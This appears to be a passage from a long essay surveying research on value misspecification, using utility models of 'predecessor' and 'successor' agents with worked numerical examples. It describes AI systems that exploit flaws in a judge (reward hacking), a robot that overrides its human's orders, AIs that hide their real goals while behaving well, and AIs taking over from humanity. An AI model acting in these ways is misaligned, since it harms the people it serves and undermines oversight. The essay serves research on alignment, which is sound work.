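Each further unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state splits the resources equally, with $x = y = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, and is worth about 6.64. A successor that cares only about happiness removes all the beauty, which leaves $2^x \le 19$. It ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, which is worth about 4.25 to the predecessor.

If the world started at $(3, 3)$, worth 6, the predecessor is worse off. If it started at $(2, 2)$, worth 4, the predecessor is slightly better off, even though the successor has destroyed something the predecessor valued.

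The successor may do some good before it does harm. The starting point $(3, 3)$ uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so a successor could first use the other 4 to increase happiness before it starts trading beauty away. The table shows its path along the combinations that use all 20 units.

| Beauty left | Most happiness it can reach | Utility to the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
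| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty yields only 0.08 units of happiness. A successor that cared even a little about beauty would refuse this trade, but one that doesn't care at all will make it for any gain, however small. The successor might not follow this route. It could also remove all the beauty at once, lowering the predecessor's utility from 6 to 3, and then bring it back up to 4.25. Neth notes that the theorems describe only where optimization ends, not how fast it gets there.

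The example satisfies compactness, yet the successor improves on the start at $(2, 2)$. Compactness guarantees harm only if the floor on beauty is low enough, and here it isn't. If beauty could fall to $-1$, the successor's final state would be worth about 3.29, which is worse than the start. If beauty could fall to $-5$, the final state would be worth $-0.68$, and the successor would have made the predecessor's world much worse for an extra 0.07 units of happiness.

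A lot therefore depends on what the floors are in practice. Hadfield-Menell interprets them as limits that the environment imposes, such as users changing their behaviour or society passing regulations. For a website these seem like real protections, since people who hate it can leave. They help much less against a successor that has taken over from humanity, because the people who would have left or passed the regulations are no longer in charge. Physical floors would remain, since a forest can't have fewer than zero trees. But replacement lowers the floor for anything that only the predecessor's resistance was protecting.

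Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility can never fall below some number, then every affordable state is at least that good. The set in the compactness condition is then the whole set of affordable states, which stretches to infinity as the attributes fall. But a successor can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, Neth feeds the sum $x + y$ into the sigmoid function,

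$$\sigma(x+y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which squeezes all values into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The best state is still at $(3.32, 3.32)$ and the successor still ends in a corner, but compactness no longer holds.

The squeezing does matter if replacement is a gamble. Suppose the world is at $(3, 3)$, a faithful successor would reach the best state, and a divergent one would ignore beauty. With utility $x + y$, replacement breaks even when the probability that the successor is faithful is $(6 - 4.25)/(6.64 - 4.25)$, or about 73%. With the sigmoid, that probability is about 91%. Both utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, but the sigmoid is flatter near the top, so it shrinks the gain from a faithful successor more than the loss from a divergent one. Knowing that an omission does harm is therefore enough to reject a successor that certainly has it, but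 not to decide whether to risk one that might have it.

### Two conditions that fit better

Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance, the second of which underlies his example of the university department. Both are based on the idea that a good world is at least somewhat well-rounded. He writes $S$ for the set of states that the available resources allow and in which no feature is below its floor (here $S$ is not the value of carrying on), $s_0$ for the starting state, and $u$ for true utility. A feature is "unmentioned" if the proxy omits it and "minimized" if it is at its floor.

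**Minimal Balance:** for every state $s$ in $S$ that maximizes true utility, some unmentioned feature is not minimized in $s$.

**Actual Balance** holds when some unmentioned feature $k$ is not minimized in $s_0$, and $u(s_0) > u(s)$ for every state $s$ in $S$ where $k$ is minimized.

Minimal Balance holds in the example of happiness and beauty because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. The successor ends with none, so it can't reach the best state from any starting point. A predecessor that knows only that Minimal Balance holds can conclude that a faithful successor would be better than the incomplete one, but not that it should keep the job.

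Actual Balance holds at $(3, 3)$ because the starting state has some beauty and no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, which is less than the starting state's value of 6. It fails at $(2, 2)$ because the state with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty is better than the starting state. The condition gives the right answer for both starting states in this example. Its guarantee of eventual harm comes from the first theorem, so it covers only successors whose optimization settles.

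Actual Balance doesn't cover every harmful omission. Consider an example with a third feature $z$, where utility is $x + y + z$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 20$, and the starting state is $(2, 2, 1)$, with utility 5. A successor that cares only about $x$ ends with about 4.17 units of it and nothing else, so the predecessor loses. But Actual Balance does not hold here, because the predecessor can spare either $y$ or $z$, though not both. A world with no $y$ could still reach utility 6.5 by splitting the resources between $x$ and $z$, and a world with no $z$ could do equally well by splitting them between $x$ and $y$. A slightly weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that the start be better than every feasible state in which *all* the unmentioned features are at their floors. The first theorem shows that the successor's final state is one of those.

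Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over shares of the resources. The best state is the fair bargain among all of them, and the proxy represents a bargain that left some of them out. It would be odd if the fair bargain gave those people nothing. This is plausible when the omitted features are important, but it is only a heuristic. Neth gives a case in which compactness holds and Minimal Balance fails, because the omitted feature takes so many resources and adds so little value that the best state contains none of it.

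Both conditions also assume less about the predecessor than compactness does. Compactness requires utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, which can have gaps, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. This partly answers another NeurIPS referee, who doubted that a fixed list of numbers mapped to a single value could capture human preferences. People who couldn't put a number on beauty might still be sure they prefer the present world to any world without it.

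### How capability and the other goals change the result

These examples fix the successor's resources, but a more capable successor can produce more. Suppose the limit in the example of happiness and beauty rises from 20 to 65. Because $2^6 + 2^0 = 65$, the successor can now produce 6 units of happiness with no beauty, which is exactly as good as the start at $(3, 3)$. With any higher limit, the predecessor gains by handing over. So Actual Balance can hold for a weak successor but fail for a strong one with the same goals, because the strong one can produce enough of the shared goods to make up for the loss of the other.

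A lower floor makes it harder for the successor to break even. If beauty could fall to $-10$, the successor would need to produce 16 units of happiness, which takes a limit of about 65,500, roughly a thousand times as much. The outcome in this example depends on whether the successor can add more to the goals it has than it takes away from the one it lacks. The second theorem holds the resources fixed and lowers the floor, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. Raising the resources while holding the floor fixed would have the opposite result.

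However, more resources can't help if the predecessor's other goals are worth nothing without the missing one. With the original limit of 20, the predecessor's utility could instead be $x \times y$, so that happiness has no value in a world without beauty. The first theorem still applies, because it requires only that the *successor's* utility rises with the features it cares about. The table compares the predecessor's utility under the three functions.

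| Utility function | Best state | Successor's final state | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 6.64 | 4.25 | 6 | 4 |
| $\sigma(x + y)$ | 0.9987 | 0.9859 | 0.9975 | 0.9820 |
| $x \times y$ | 11.04 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

When the utilities multiply, the successor's final state is worth nothing to the predecessor, even if the limit is raised to a million. Actual Balance holds for every start that has some of both features. Yudkowsky's examples of missing boredom or experience are close to this case. When the utilities add, the retained share is 64% in the example, and it falls towards 50% as the limit rises but never goes below that.

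The successor may also lack the goal completely and care instead about something that usually accompanies it. Neth shows that the first theorem also covers this case. Suppose the predecessor cares only about happiness, but has always found that beautiful places are happy ones, and builds a successor that cares only about beauty. With the limit of 20, the successor produces 4.25 units of beauty and no happiness, while a faithful one would have produced 4.25 units of happiness. Happiness and beauty went together only as long as nobody pursued one hard enough to need the resources that supported the other.

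### The status quo is not always the right baseline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, like Neth, measure harm against the starting state, which is the right baseline only if the world would otherwise stay as it is.

Suppose the world is at $(2, 2)$ and the predecessor could reach $(3, 3)$ on its own. The successor that ignores beauty would raise the value from 4 to 4.25, but the predecessor should still refuse it, because the value would reach 6 if the predecessor carried on. Now suppose the world is at $(3, 3)$, the predecessor is dying, and the world will decay to $(1, 1)$ without maintenance. The successor would lower the value from 6 to 4.25, but without a successor it would fall to 2. Actual Balance fails in the first example and holds in the second, so a predecessor relying on it alone would decide wrongly both times. When deciding about replacement, the predecessor should apply Actual Balance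 to the state that would follow if it refused the successor, instead of the current state.

### Missing goals and surplus goals

A predecessor that isn't sure exactly what it values could either include a doubtful goal in its successor or leave it out. Hadfield-Menell tested a version of this choice in a simulation where a robot works out what a person wants from the person's orders. The robot then either follows each order or does something it expects the person to like better. Because the person sometimes orders the wrong action, a robot that understood the person's goals could do better than one that always obeyed.

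The person's goals in the simulation depended on ten features. Some robots had a model that was missing one or more features, while others had a complete model plus up to ten irrelevant ones. After ten rounds, both kinds of error hurt performance. The robots with extra features were too obedient and missed chances to correct the person's mistakes. After a hundred rounds, they had learned to ignore the irrelevant features, which no longer hurt their performance. The robots with missing features never recovered. They kept overriding orders they should have followed, and could do worse than if they had simply obeyed.

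A robot whose model of a person's goals is missing a feature can do worse than one that simply obeys, probably because it treats orders given for the sake of that feature as mistakes. More data can't correct this, because the robot can't represent the real reason for those orders. An obedient robot carries out the decisions of the person, who is the predecessor here, so a robot that does worse than obedience is worse than letting the predecessor carry on.

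Hadfield-Menell concluded that designers should err on the side of giving the robot too complex a model. That seems right for a successor that is still learning from its predecessor. But the extra features became harmless only because the robots kept receiving orders and learned from them to give those features no weight. A successor with a fixed utility function that includes something its predecessor never cared about will keep spending resources on it, and will have no orders from which to learn to stop.

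## Successors that share every goal but weigh or apply it wrongly

A successor can care about everything its predecessor cares about and still have the wrong utility function. It may misjudge a few outcomes, or it may value all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and colleagues, works out when such mistakes can end in disaster. In the paper, humans are the predecessor and a trained AI is the successor. The researchers who train the AI can't make its utility function $g$ identical to the human one, $f$, but they can guarantee that $g$ passes some test of similarity. The paper examines whether a disastrous successor could still pass that test.

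### Optimizing power

In the model, the world can be in any of a set of states, each with some probability before anyone optimizes. An optimizer changes these probabilities to suit a target utility function. Its optimizing power, a number $k$, determines how far it changes them. At $k = 0$ nothing changes. As $k$ rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as $k$ grows without limit, the world becomes almost certain to be in a state that scores at or near the top. The definition allows any method of changing the probabilities that meets these conditions.

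One example is the Boltzmann optimizer. If state $x$ starts with probability $p(x)$, its probability after optimization is

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

The formula multiplies each state's starting probability by $e^{kg(x)}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A preference that hardly affects what a weak optimizer does can therefore largely determine what a strong one does. If the successor scores one state 0.1 higher than another, this multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.1 at $k = 1$, by 2.7 at $k = 10$ and by about 22,000 at $k = 100$.

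Cross and colleagues call $g$ catastrophic for $f$ if optimizing $g$ drives the expected value of $f$ to its lowest possible level as $k$ grows without limit. They call $g$ $\eta$-catastrophic if the expected value only falls to some number $\eta$ or lower. Both definitions require this to happen for every optimizer and every set of starting probabilities. But they only concern the limit, so a catastrophic successor of modest power might do no harm.

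### One wrong score among many

The simplest version has a finite number $|X|$ of states. Humans and the successor both score every state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The test guarantees that they disagree on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states.

If humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic successor can pass the test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

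A single wrong score is enough to make a successor bring about the worst state. The successor can agree with humans about everything except that state, which it scores as 1, higher than any other. Any optimizer using these scores then ends up there. The only way to rule this out is to allow no scoring errors.

If humans do rate some states as perfect, and use at least three different scores overall, the threshold is

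$$\beta \ge \frac{|X_{f=1}| + 1}{|X|}$$

where $|X_{f=1}|$ is the number of perfect states. One wrong score no longer guarantees disaster, because the worst state only ties with the perfect ones and an optimizer might settle on any of them. A catastrophic successor has to mark down every perfect state as well as marking up the worst one. If 5 states out of 100 are perfect, that takes 6 errors.

The paper's example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. Humans want both trains to go straight on. Turning one train delays it, and turning both makes them crash.

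| Outcome | Human value | Successor's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose all four outcomes are equally likely at the start. The Boltzmann formula then gives these results for a successor with the wrong score and for a faithful one with the same optimizing power:

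| $k$ | Chance of a crash under the divergent successor | Human value, divergent | Human value, faithful | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00004 | 0.90 | 0.005% |

The row for $k = 0$ is the baseline with no optimizer, and in this example even the weakest divergent successor is slightly worse than none. This result depends on the starting probabilities, because under the Boltzmann formula a little more power helps humans exactly when $f$ and $g$ are positively correlated across the states, weighted by each state's current probability. With a one-in-four chance of a crash, the disagreement about crashes slightly outweighs the agreement about everything else.

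If a crash had only a 1% chance at the start and the other three outcomes were equally likely, the divergent successor would look very good at first. Expected human value would start at 0.66, rise to 0.70 at $k = 1$ and 0.81 at $k = 10$, then drop to 0.56 at $k = 30$ and about 0.001 at $k = 100$. Someone who watched the successor improve up to $k = 10$ would see no sign of the later drop in those figures.

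A junction with 20 switches has over a million configurations, so the researchers would need an error rate below one in a million to be sure of excluding a catastrophic successor. Perfect states make the test less demanding, but a successor that passes it can still be unsafe. Suppose humans rated the outcome where both trains go straight as 1 instead of 0.9. A successor whose only mistake is to score the crash as 1 too is no longer catastrophic, or even $\eta$-catastrophic for any $\eta$ below 1, because some optimizers would always send the trains straight. But a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities would end up crashing the trains half the time. Its expected value would be 0.5, below the 0.525 that humans would get by leaving the switches to chance.

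The protection from perfect states also depends on the shared scale. Dividing every human score in the original table by 0.9 would make the best outcome perfect without changing any human preference, even between gambles. The threshold would then rise from one error to two. The higher threshold only makes sense if the successor can't score anything above the best imaginable human outcome. Nothing obvious prevents a real successor from liking a crash more than humans like anything, so the one-error threshold seems safer to plan around.

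### How rarity delays the damage

The same formula appears in work on language models. Developers often train a model to score well with an automated judge while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes for simplicity that this training produces exactly the Boltzmann distribution, with $k$ larger when the penalty is weaker.

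They consider a model that gives a bad answer with a small probability $\epsilon$. The judge mistakenly scores bad answers higher than good ones by a margin $\gamma$. After training, the odds of a bad answer are

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,e^{k\gamma}$$

so the model gives bad answers half the time once $k$ reaches $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With a margin of 1, that happens at $k = 4.6$ if 1% of the original answers were bad. If only one in a million were bad, it happens at $k = 13.8$. Making the mistake ten thousand times rarer only triples the power needed to bring it out.

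Checks on ordinary answers would probably miss the problem. In the one-in-a-million case, the judge's mean squared error on the original model's answers is about 0.000004, so the judge looks almost perfectly accurate.

### A spike too thin for the test to find

Real worlds have too many states for a short list, so the second version of the model treats a state as a point in an $n$-dimensional box, which could record the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Utility functions are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test tolerates small errors better than the first version's does. It draws states at random and guarantees that the chance of $f$ and $g$ differing by more than $\alpha$ is below $\beta$.

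Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic successor can pass this test for every human utility function, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, as long as they are above zero. The proof builds one out of $f$ itself:

1. Trim the extremes. If $\alpha = 0.01$, raise every score below 0.005 to 0.005 and cut every score above 0.995 to 0.995. These changes are too small to fail the test.
2. Find a state $b$ that humans rate at 0. Give it a score of 1, with scores falling away steadily in all directions until they meet the trimmed function at a small distance $\delta$.
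3. Do the reverse at some other state, so that the new function reaches 0 somewhere too.
4. Shrink $\delta$ until the test has less than a $\beta$ chance of drawing a state from either spike.

The successor now has a unique favourite state, and it is one of the worst by human standards. As $k$ grows, the world ends up close to $b$, and because $f$ is continuous, everything close to $b$ is nearly worthless too. The trimming in the first step removes the protection that perfect states gave in the finite case, because the successor can mark all of them down by half a percent without this counting as an error under the test.

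The spike needn't be narrow for random sampling to almost always miss it. In a ten-dimensional box, a ball whose radius is a tenth of the box's width fills less than a billionth of the volume, and a world described atom by atom has vastly more than ten dimensions.

Testing the worst state itself gives only limited protection. If $b$ is the only state that humans rate at 0 and the test always draws $b$, a successor that passes can't be fully catastrophic. But its spike could be right beside $b$, where human value is arbitrarily close to 0. A guarantee that covered every state would be much stronger, but nobody can check every state. If $f$ and $g$ never differed by more than 0.01, the successor could underrate the best state by at most 0.01 and overrate its own favourite by at most 0.01, so its choice would be at most 0.02 worse for humans than the best state.

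The theorem assumes that the researchers choose where to sample before they know where the spike is. They could instead look at the states that the successor would bring about. Dandapanthula and colleagues take a step in this direction by having experts correct the automated judge on examples that include answers a model trained on that judge might come to favour. In their simplified model, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how rare the bad answers are, whereas with ordinary answers it grows as the bad ones get rarer. In tests on writing clinical notes and on a task about sycophancy, their method reduced exploitation of the judge's mistakes, while correction based on ordinary answers did not. Their guarantees assume that the judge is not too far wrong at the start, which they admit usually can't be verified. For a successor that will optimize the whole world, the researchers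 would also have to predict which states it would bring about without letting it bring them about.

### Agreement on every attribute, but not on the exchange rate

In the third version, human value depends on a list of attributes, and the successor values every one of them, whereas the successors that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied left some out. All else equal, it prefers more of each attribute, just as humans do. Only the rate at which it would give up one attribute for another may be wrong. Cross and colleagues call its utility function a trade-off proxy. Somebody could easily end up with such a proxy. Neth describes a person who values a weighted sum of two features but has no idea what the weights are, and uses the plain sum instead.

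A successor like this will take more of any attribute if it can do so without having less of another. So it ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations where any gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. Humans may value some points on the frontier much less than others. Cross and colleagues proved that if the feasible set is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists exactly when humans value some point on the frontier at $\eta$ or less. Some successor that shares every attribute will therefore pick the point on the frontier that humans value least.

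The proof shows that any point on the frontier can be an agent's unique favourite. No feasible combination is better than that point in one attribute and at least as good in the rest, so we can draw a curve (or, with more than two attributes, a surface) that touches the feasible set only at that point. An agent that is indifferent between all the combinations on the curve, and prefers anything beyond it, will choose that point.

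One example is an AI that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals, so the options range from a few excellent meals to a great many terrible ones. One possible successor would choose to serve as many terrible meals as the budget allows. It cares about satisfaction, but at every point in that range it values the extra meals more than the satisfaction lost.

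The harm from wrong weights depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose humans value $2a + b$ and the successor values $a + 2b$, where neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative. The table compares three feasible sets.

| Feasible set | Best for humans | Chosen by the successor | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \le 5$ and $b \le 5$ | $a = 5$, $b = 5$, worth 15 | $a = 5$, $b = 5$, worth 15 | 100% |
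| $2^a + 2^b \le 20$ | $a = 3.74$, $b = 2.74$, worth 10.2 | $a = 2.74$, $b = 3.74$, worth 9.2 | 90% |
| $a + b \le 5$ | $a = 5$, $b = 0$, worth 10 | $a = 0$, $b = 5$, worth 5 | 50% |

In the first set, the attributes don't compete. The frontier is a single point, so every successor that values both attributes picks it. The second is the feasible set from the example of happiness and beauty, where each extra unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the other, which discourages extremes. The successor would give up $a$ completely only if it valued $b$ at least nineteen times as much as $a$, and even then it would keep 42% of the value. In the third, each extra unit of one attribute always requires giving up the same amount of the other, so the successor picks a corner, with all of one attribute and none of the other.

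The restaurant would be safer if customers could walk out, just as a website is safer when its users can leave. If satisfaction fell too far, the number of meals would fall too, so the frontier would no longer include the terrible end.

The result also sets a limit on the harm. A successor that values every attribute can't end up worse than the worst frontier point, which is worth 4.25 in the second feasible set. If carrying on would leave the world at $a = b = 1$, worth 3, humans gain from any such successor, however wrong its weights. If carrying on would lead to $a = b = 3$, worth 9, the successor with swapped weights is still a slight improvement, but the worst one would lose more than half the value.

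Starting points well inside the frontier may be common. *vojtakovarik's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, criticized the models of missing attributes for assuming that every improvement uses more resources. Two neighbours who drop their plans to burn down each other's houses save effort and are both better off, but those models exclude such cases. The theorem about trade-offs doesn't need that assumption, because it allows any bounded feasible set. A successor could find many improvements that need no extra resources before it had to sacrifice anything.

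For a trade-off proxy to be fully catastrophic, the feasible set must contain a combination that can't be compared with any other, because every alternative has more of one attribute and less of another. None of the sets in the table has one, since each includes a world with nothing of either attribute, which is worse than all the rest and which no successor that values both would choose. A narrow diamond that slopes from top left to bottom right has such points at its two far corners. Cross and colleagues regard shapes like this as possible but unnatural, and think the same of shapes that prevent all harm. If only the weights are wrong, humans are therefore more likely to lose part of the value than all of it.

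A small error can still flip the choice from best to worst when the feasible set is very flat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can win a large prize only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state, and then has to wait a long time for another chance. Say the prize is worth 100, the intermediate state has a reward of $-1$ per step, and the agent can win the prize about once in a thousand steps. The agent can average at most about 0.1 per step. Suppose its utility function mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5. The agent will stay there forever, getting 5 per step according to its own utility function, while its designer gets $-1$ per step, the worst possible result.

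The error is small compared with the prize, but large enough to make the successor treat a bad intermediate state as good. So this successor is not a trade-off proxy, and the limit on harm doesn't apply to it. A machine that learns from human choices can easily make this kind of mistake. If Alice eats vegetables only for her health, an assistant that watches her may conclude that she enjoys them.

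### What existence leaves open

Cross and colleagues' theorems show that a harmful successor could pass the test, but they don't show that training would produce one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* is explicit about this and calls the function with the spikes "not particularly natural". Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strong. The theorems are enough to refute the claim that passing the test guarantees safety, and the paper recommends designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, instead of relying on tests alone. But a predecessor can't compare its chances with the break-even probability without knowing how likely each possible successor is.

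Training may favour simple functions, as some machine learning research suggests. If so, a function with an arbitrary spike should be less likely than one without, because it seems more complicated. Theorists make this precise with a simplicity prior. They imagine feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and define a function's probability as the chance that the bits form a program for it. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance, so functions with short programs get higher probabilities.

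However, a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and there are infinitely many universal machines. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up to the work on fragility, shows that the choice of machine can make catastrophe as likely or as unlikely as you like. For example, suppose we modify an ordinary universal machine. If a program begins with ten zeros, the new machine runs the rest as usual. Otherwise, it outputs one particular catastrophic function that passes the test. The new machine can run every program, so it is still universal, but it gives that function a probability of over 99.9%. If we choose a harmless function instead, catastrophe becomes very unlikely.

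This is an old problem for theories of prediction based on simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that the choice of machine is widely seen as one of the main challenges for Ray Solomonoff's theory, which predicts the future with a prior of this kind. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but every extra bit halves a program's probability, so a constant of ten bits can change it by a factor of about a thousand. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky choice of machine could make even AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, misbehave drastically.

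*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses the usual reply, that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering because all such priors come to agree as data accumulate. This doesn't help much here, because data can separate two functions only if they include states where the functions differ, and the example puts the spike at a state the test almost never reaches.

Nobody thinks that a real training process resembles the rigged machine. An argument for which machine is right would help a lot, but it might not be reassuring. If human values are complex, a simplicity prior favours simpler functions that pass the test over the true one, and some of those simpler functions may be harmful. A commenter on *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* also doubted that the prior suits learned functions at all, since training on a huge amount of data might produce a function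 about as complex as the data.

Estimates of likelihood therefore have to come from stronger assumptions or from experiments, and the results so far are mixed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which optimizing over a large set of outcomes is catastrophic with high probability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations with the right goals but the wrong weights. Of the four sets of weights they tried, the true reward dropped under one as the agents' neural networks grew larger, and under another as an agent trained for longer.

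## What counts as a small difference, and how often small ones do harm

The slightly wrong successors that people actually build might not be catastrophic, even if some possible ones could be. The researcher Katja Grace argued this in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, with humanity as the predecessor and an AI as the successor. She presented the post as an account of her own confusions, and some replies asked what "slightly wrong" means.

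### Learning a goal instead of writing it down

Illustrations of fragility usually involve someone writing down human values and leaving out boredom or consciousness. Grace doubted that anyone would have to specify a successor's goals that way. Machine-learning systems produce good pictures of faces by training on photographs, whereas a written definition of a face would produce poor ones. She expected a system that learned about human flourishing from many scenarios to get much closer to human values than a written description would, though even a written description might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

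She also thought that learned goals would be wrong in less harmful ways. Leaving out consciousness is like forgetting that faces have nostrils, and a modern system's imperfect idea of a face rarely has a gap like that. If she is right, a successor with learned goals is more like one that values everything its predecessor does, but at slightly wrong rates, than one that lacks a goal completely. Slightly wrong rates usually lose part of the value.

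A commenter replied that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. This is a good objection to the face analogy, because a system that draws faces aims for typical ones, while a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search naively for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they get noise and strange patterns instead of a perfect example. People are also much better at recognizing faces than good futures, so they might not notice errors in what the system learned.

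Grace thought it mattered more whether the AI would take over suddenly and keep its values forever. If it gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting it, and the result would depend on whether they corrected it faster than its influence grew. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure partly keep them in check. Even if the AI's values eventually became permanent, she guessed that the retained share could be high, and that people might still see its future as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible. She gave no estimate and said she hadn't seen much analysis of these questions.

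### How to measure the difference

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Grace's summary of the fragility argument took the idea of distance for granted. Outcomes that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and vice versa. So value could be robust by one measure of distance and fragile by another. In the theorems of Cross and colleagues, for example, tiny errors in every state are nearly harmless, but large errors in a tiny fraction of states can be catastrophic.

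Wentworth suggested a toy model. Take the best possible world, $w^*$, and consider small changes $\delta_i$ away from it in various directions. With suitably chosen directions, the predecessor's utility is roughly

$$u(w) \approx u(w^*) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how steeply utility falls in direction $i$. Suppose the best world is worth 100, and there are two directions, with $\lambda_1 = 200$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.02$. A successor whose favourite world is one unit away in the first direction loses all 100. If it is one unit away in the second, it loses only 0.01. If physics, law or anything else prevents changes in the first direction, even a careless successor does little damage nearby.

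Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. One is that it describes only worlds close to the best one, and a very capable successor might produce a world far from it. The units of distance are also arbitrary. If we defined the distance between two worlds as the difference in their value, a small distance would never cause a large loss, but this would be true by definition and we would learn nothing about real successors. A useful measure has to reflect the mistakes that are likely to happen. Wentworth thought that if one AI took over quickly, the relevant measure would probably depend on what that AI treats as similar. If many AI-run companies shaped the future together, outcomes with similar profits might count as similar.

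Another commenter replied that machine learning seems good at learning measures of similarity, as its success with images suggests. Wentworth answered that a system can predict images very well without sharing human concepts, and that nobody knows how to check whether it shares them. He compared relying on past success to building the world's largest bridge by scaling up an ordinary design without running simulations. The commenter was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee. A predecessor deciding whether to hand over needs a probability, so a reliable prediction can be enough. But if a divergent successor would be disastrous, even a small error in the prediction could reverse the decision.

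Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, described fragility as how much the value of the final outcome changes when something about the system changes. He thought both sides were also overlooking that whether value is fragile has no definite answer until we specify what changes and how the system then behaves. A flawed utility function may be disastrous in an agent that maximizes it but fairly harmless in a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better options. Turner also imagined recommendation algorithms arriving in a society that already knew how to manage the effects of machine learning, where the same training errors would have done less harm.

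Wentworth preferred to study utility functions separately from the rest of the system, so that one result could apply to many scenarios. The two of them agreed on a question of this kind: of the worlds the system could reach, how valuable to the predecessor is the one that the successor's utility function ranks highest, compared with the best one? If a worthless world counts as zero, this comparison gives the retained share. It still assumes that the successor maximizes its utility function, so it doesn't cover the quantilizer.

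This explains how Grace and Yudkowsky could disagree about fragility without disagreeing about human values. In Yudkowsky's examples, an agent lacks a whole value and optimizes without limit, while Grace had in mind small errors in learned values that people can still correct.

### Strange motives that still behave well

Carlsmith considered a different kind of mismatch in a later essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs alien drives that produce good behaviour in training but lead to disaster in more powerful systems. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, thought it plausible that the drives would be alien, and he accepted for the sake of argument that optimizing extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right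 produces a nearly worthless world. But he denied that disaster follows, because he thought people need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, rather than one they would trust to optimize the whole future.

He imagined one AI that refuses to lie because it values honesty, and another that values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it encounters, and in a way that permits a catastrophe. Two people can also disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act would be honest, and both still be trustworthy.

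Carlsmith compared this to the difference between recognizing photographs of cats and creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they work well on most new photographs. Creating the most cat-like image is harder because it involves searching for the places where the learned concept is wrong. He thought that a rule against lying works more like a classifier, because it filters out some actions and the AI chooses among the rest for other reasons. Even an AI that always chose the most schmonest action might do something odd without trying to take over the world. An AI with long-term goals also has the usual instrumental reason to seek power.

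As evidence, Carlsmith pointed to the fairly good behaviour of current AIs in situations that differ from their training. He complained that people often treat their failures as evidence that alignment is hard without treating their successes as evidence that it is easy. But the successes mostly come from AIs that had no realistic chance of taking over, and he was very worried that some AIs might behave well only to hide their real goals. An AI with a strong long-term goal might also get around a rule by finding a harmful action that the rule doesn't quite cover.

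So alien motives don't have to end in catastrophe. The essay is less reassuring about full replacement, where the successor decides what the future will be like, because Carlsmith granted the fragility claim for that case. Yudkowsky himself no longer relies much on the claim. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he said that current methods are too crude to produce a near miss. He expects them to produce goals that look roughly right in training but whose ideal outcome is very far from what people hoped for.

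### Scores that improve while the work gets worse

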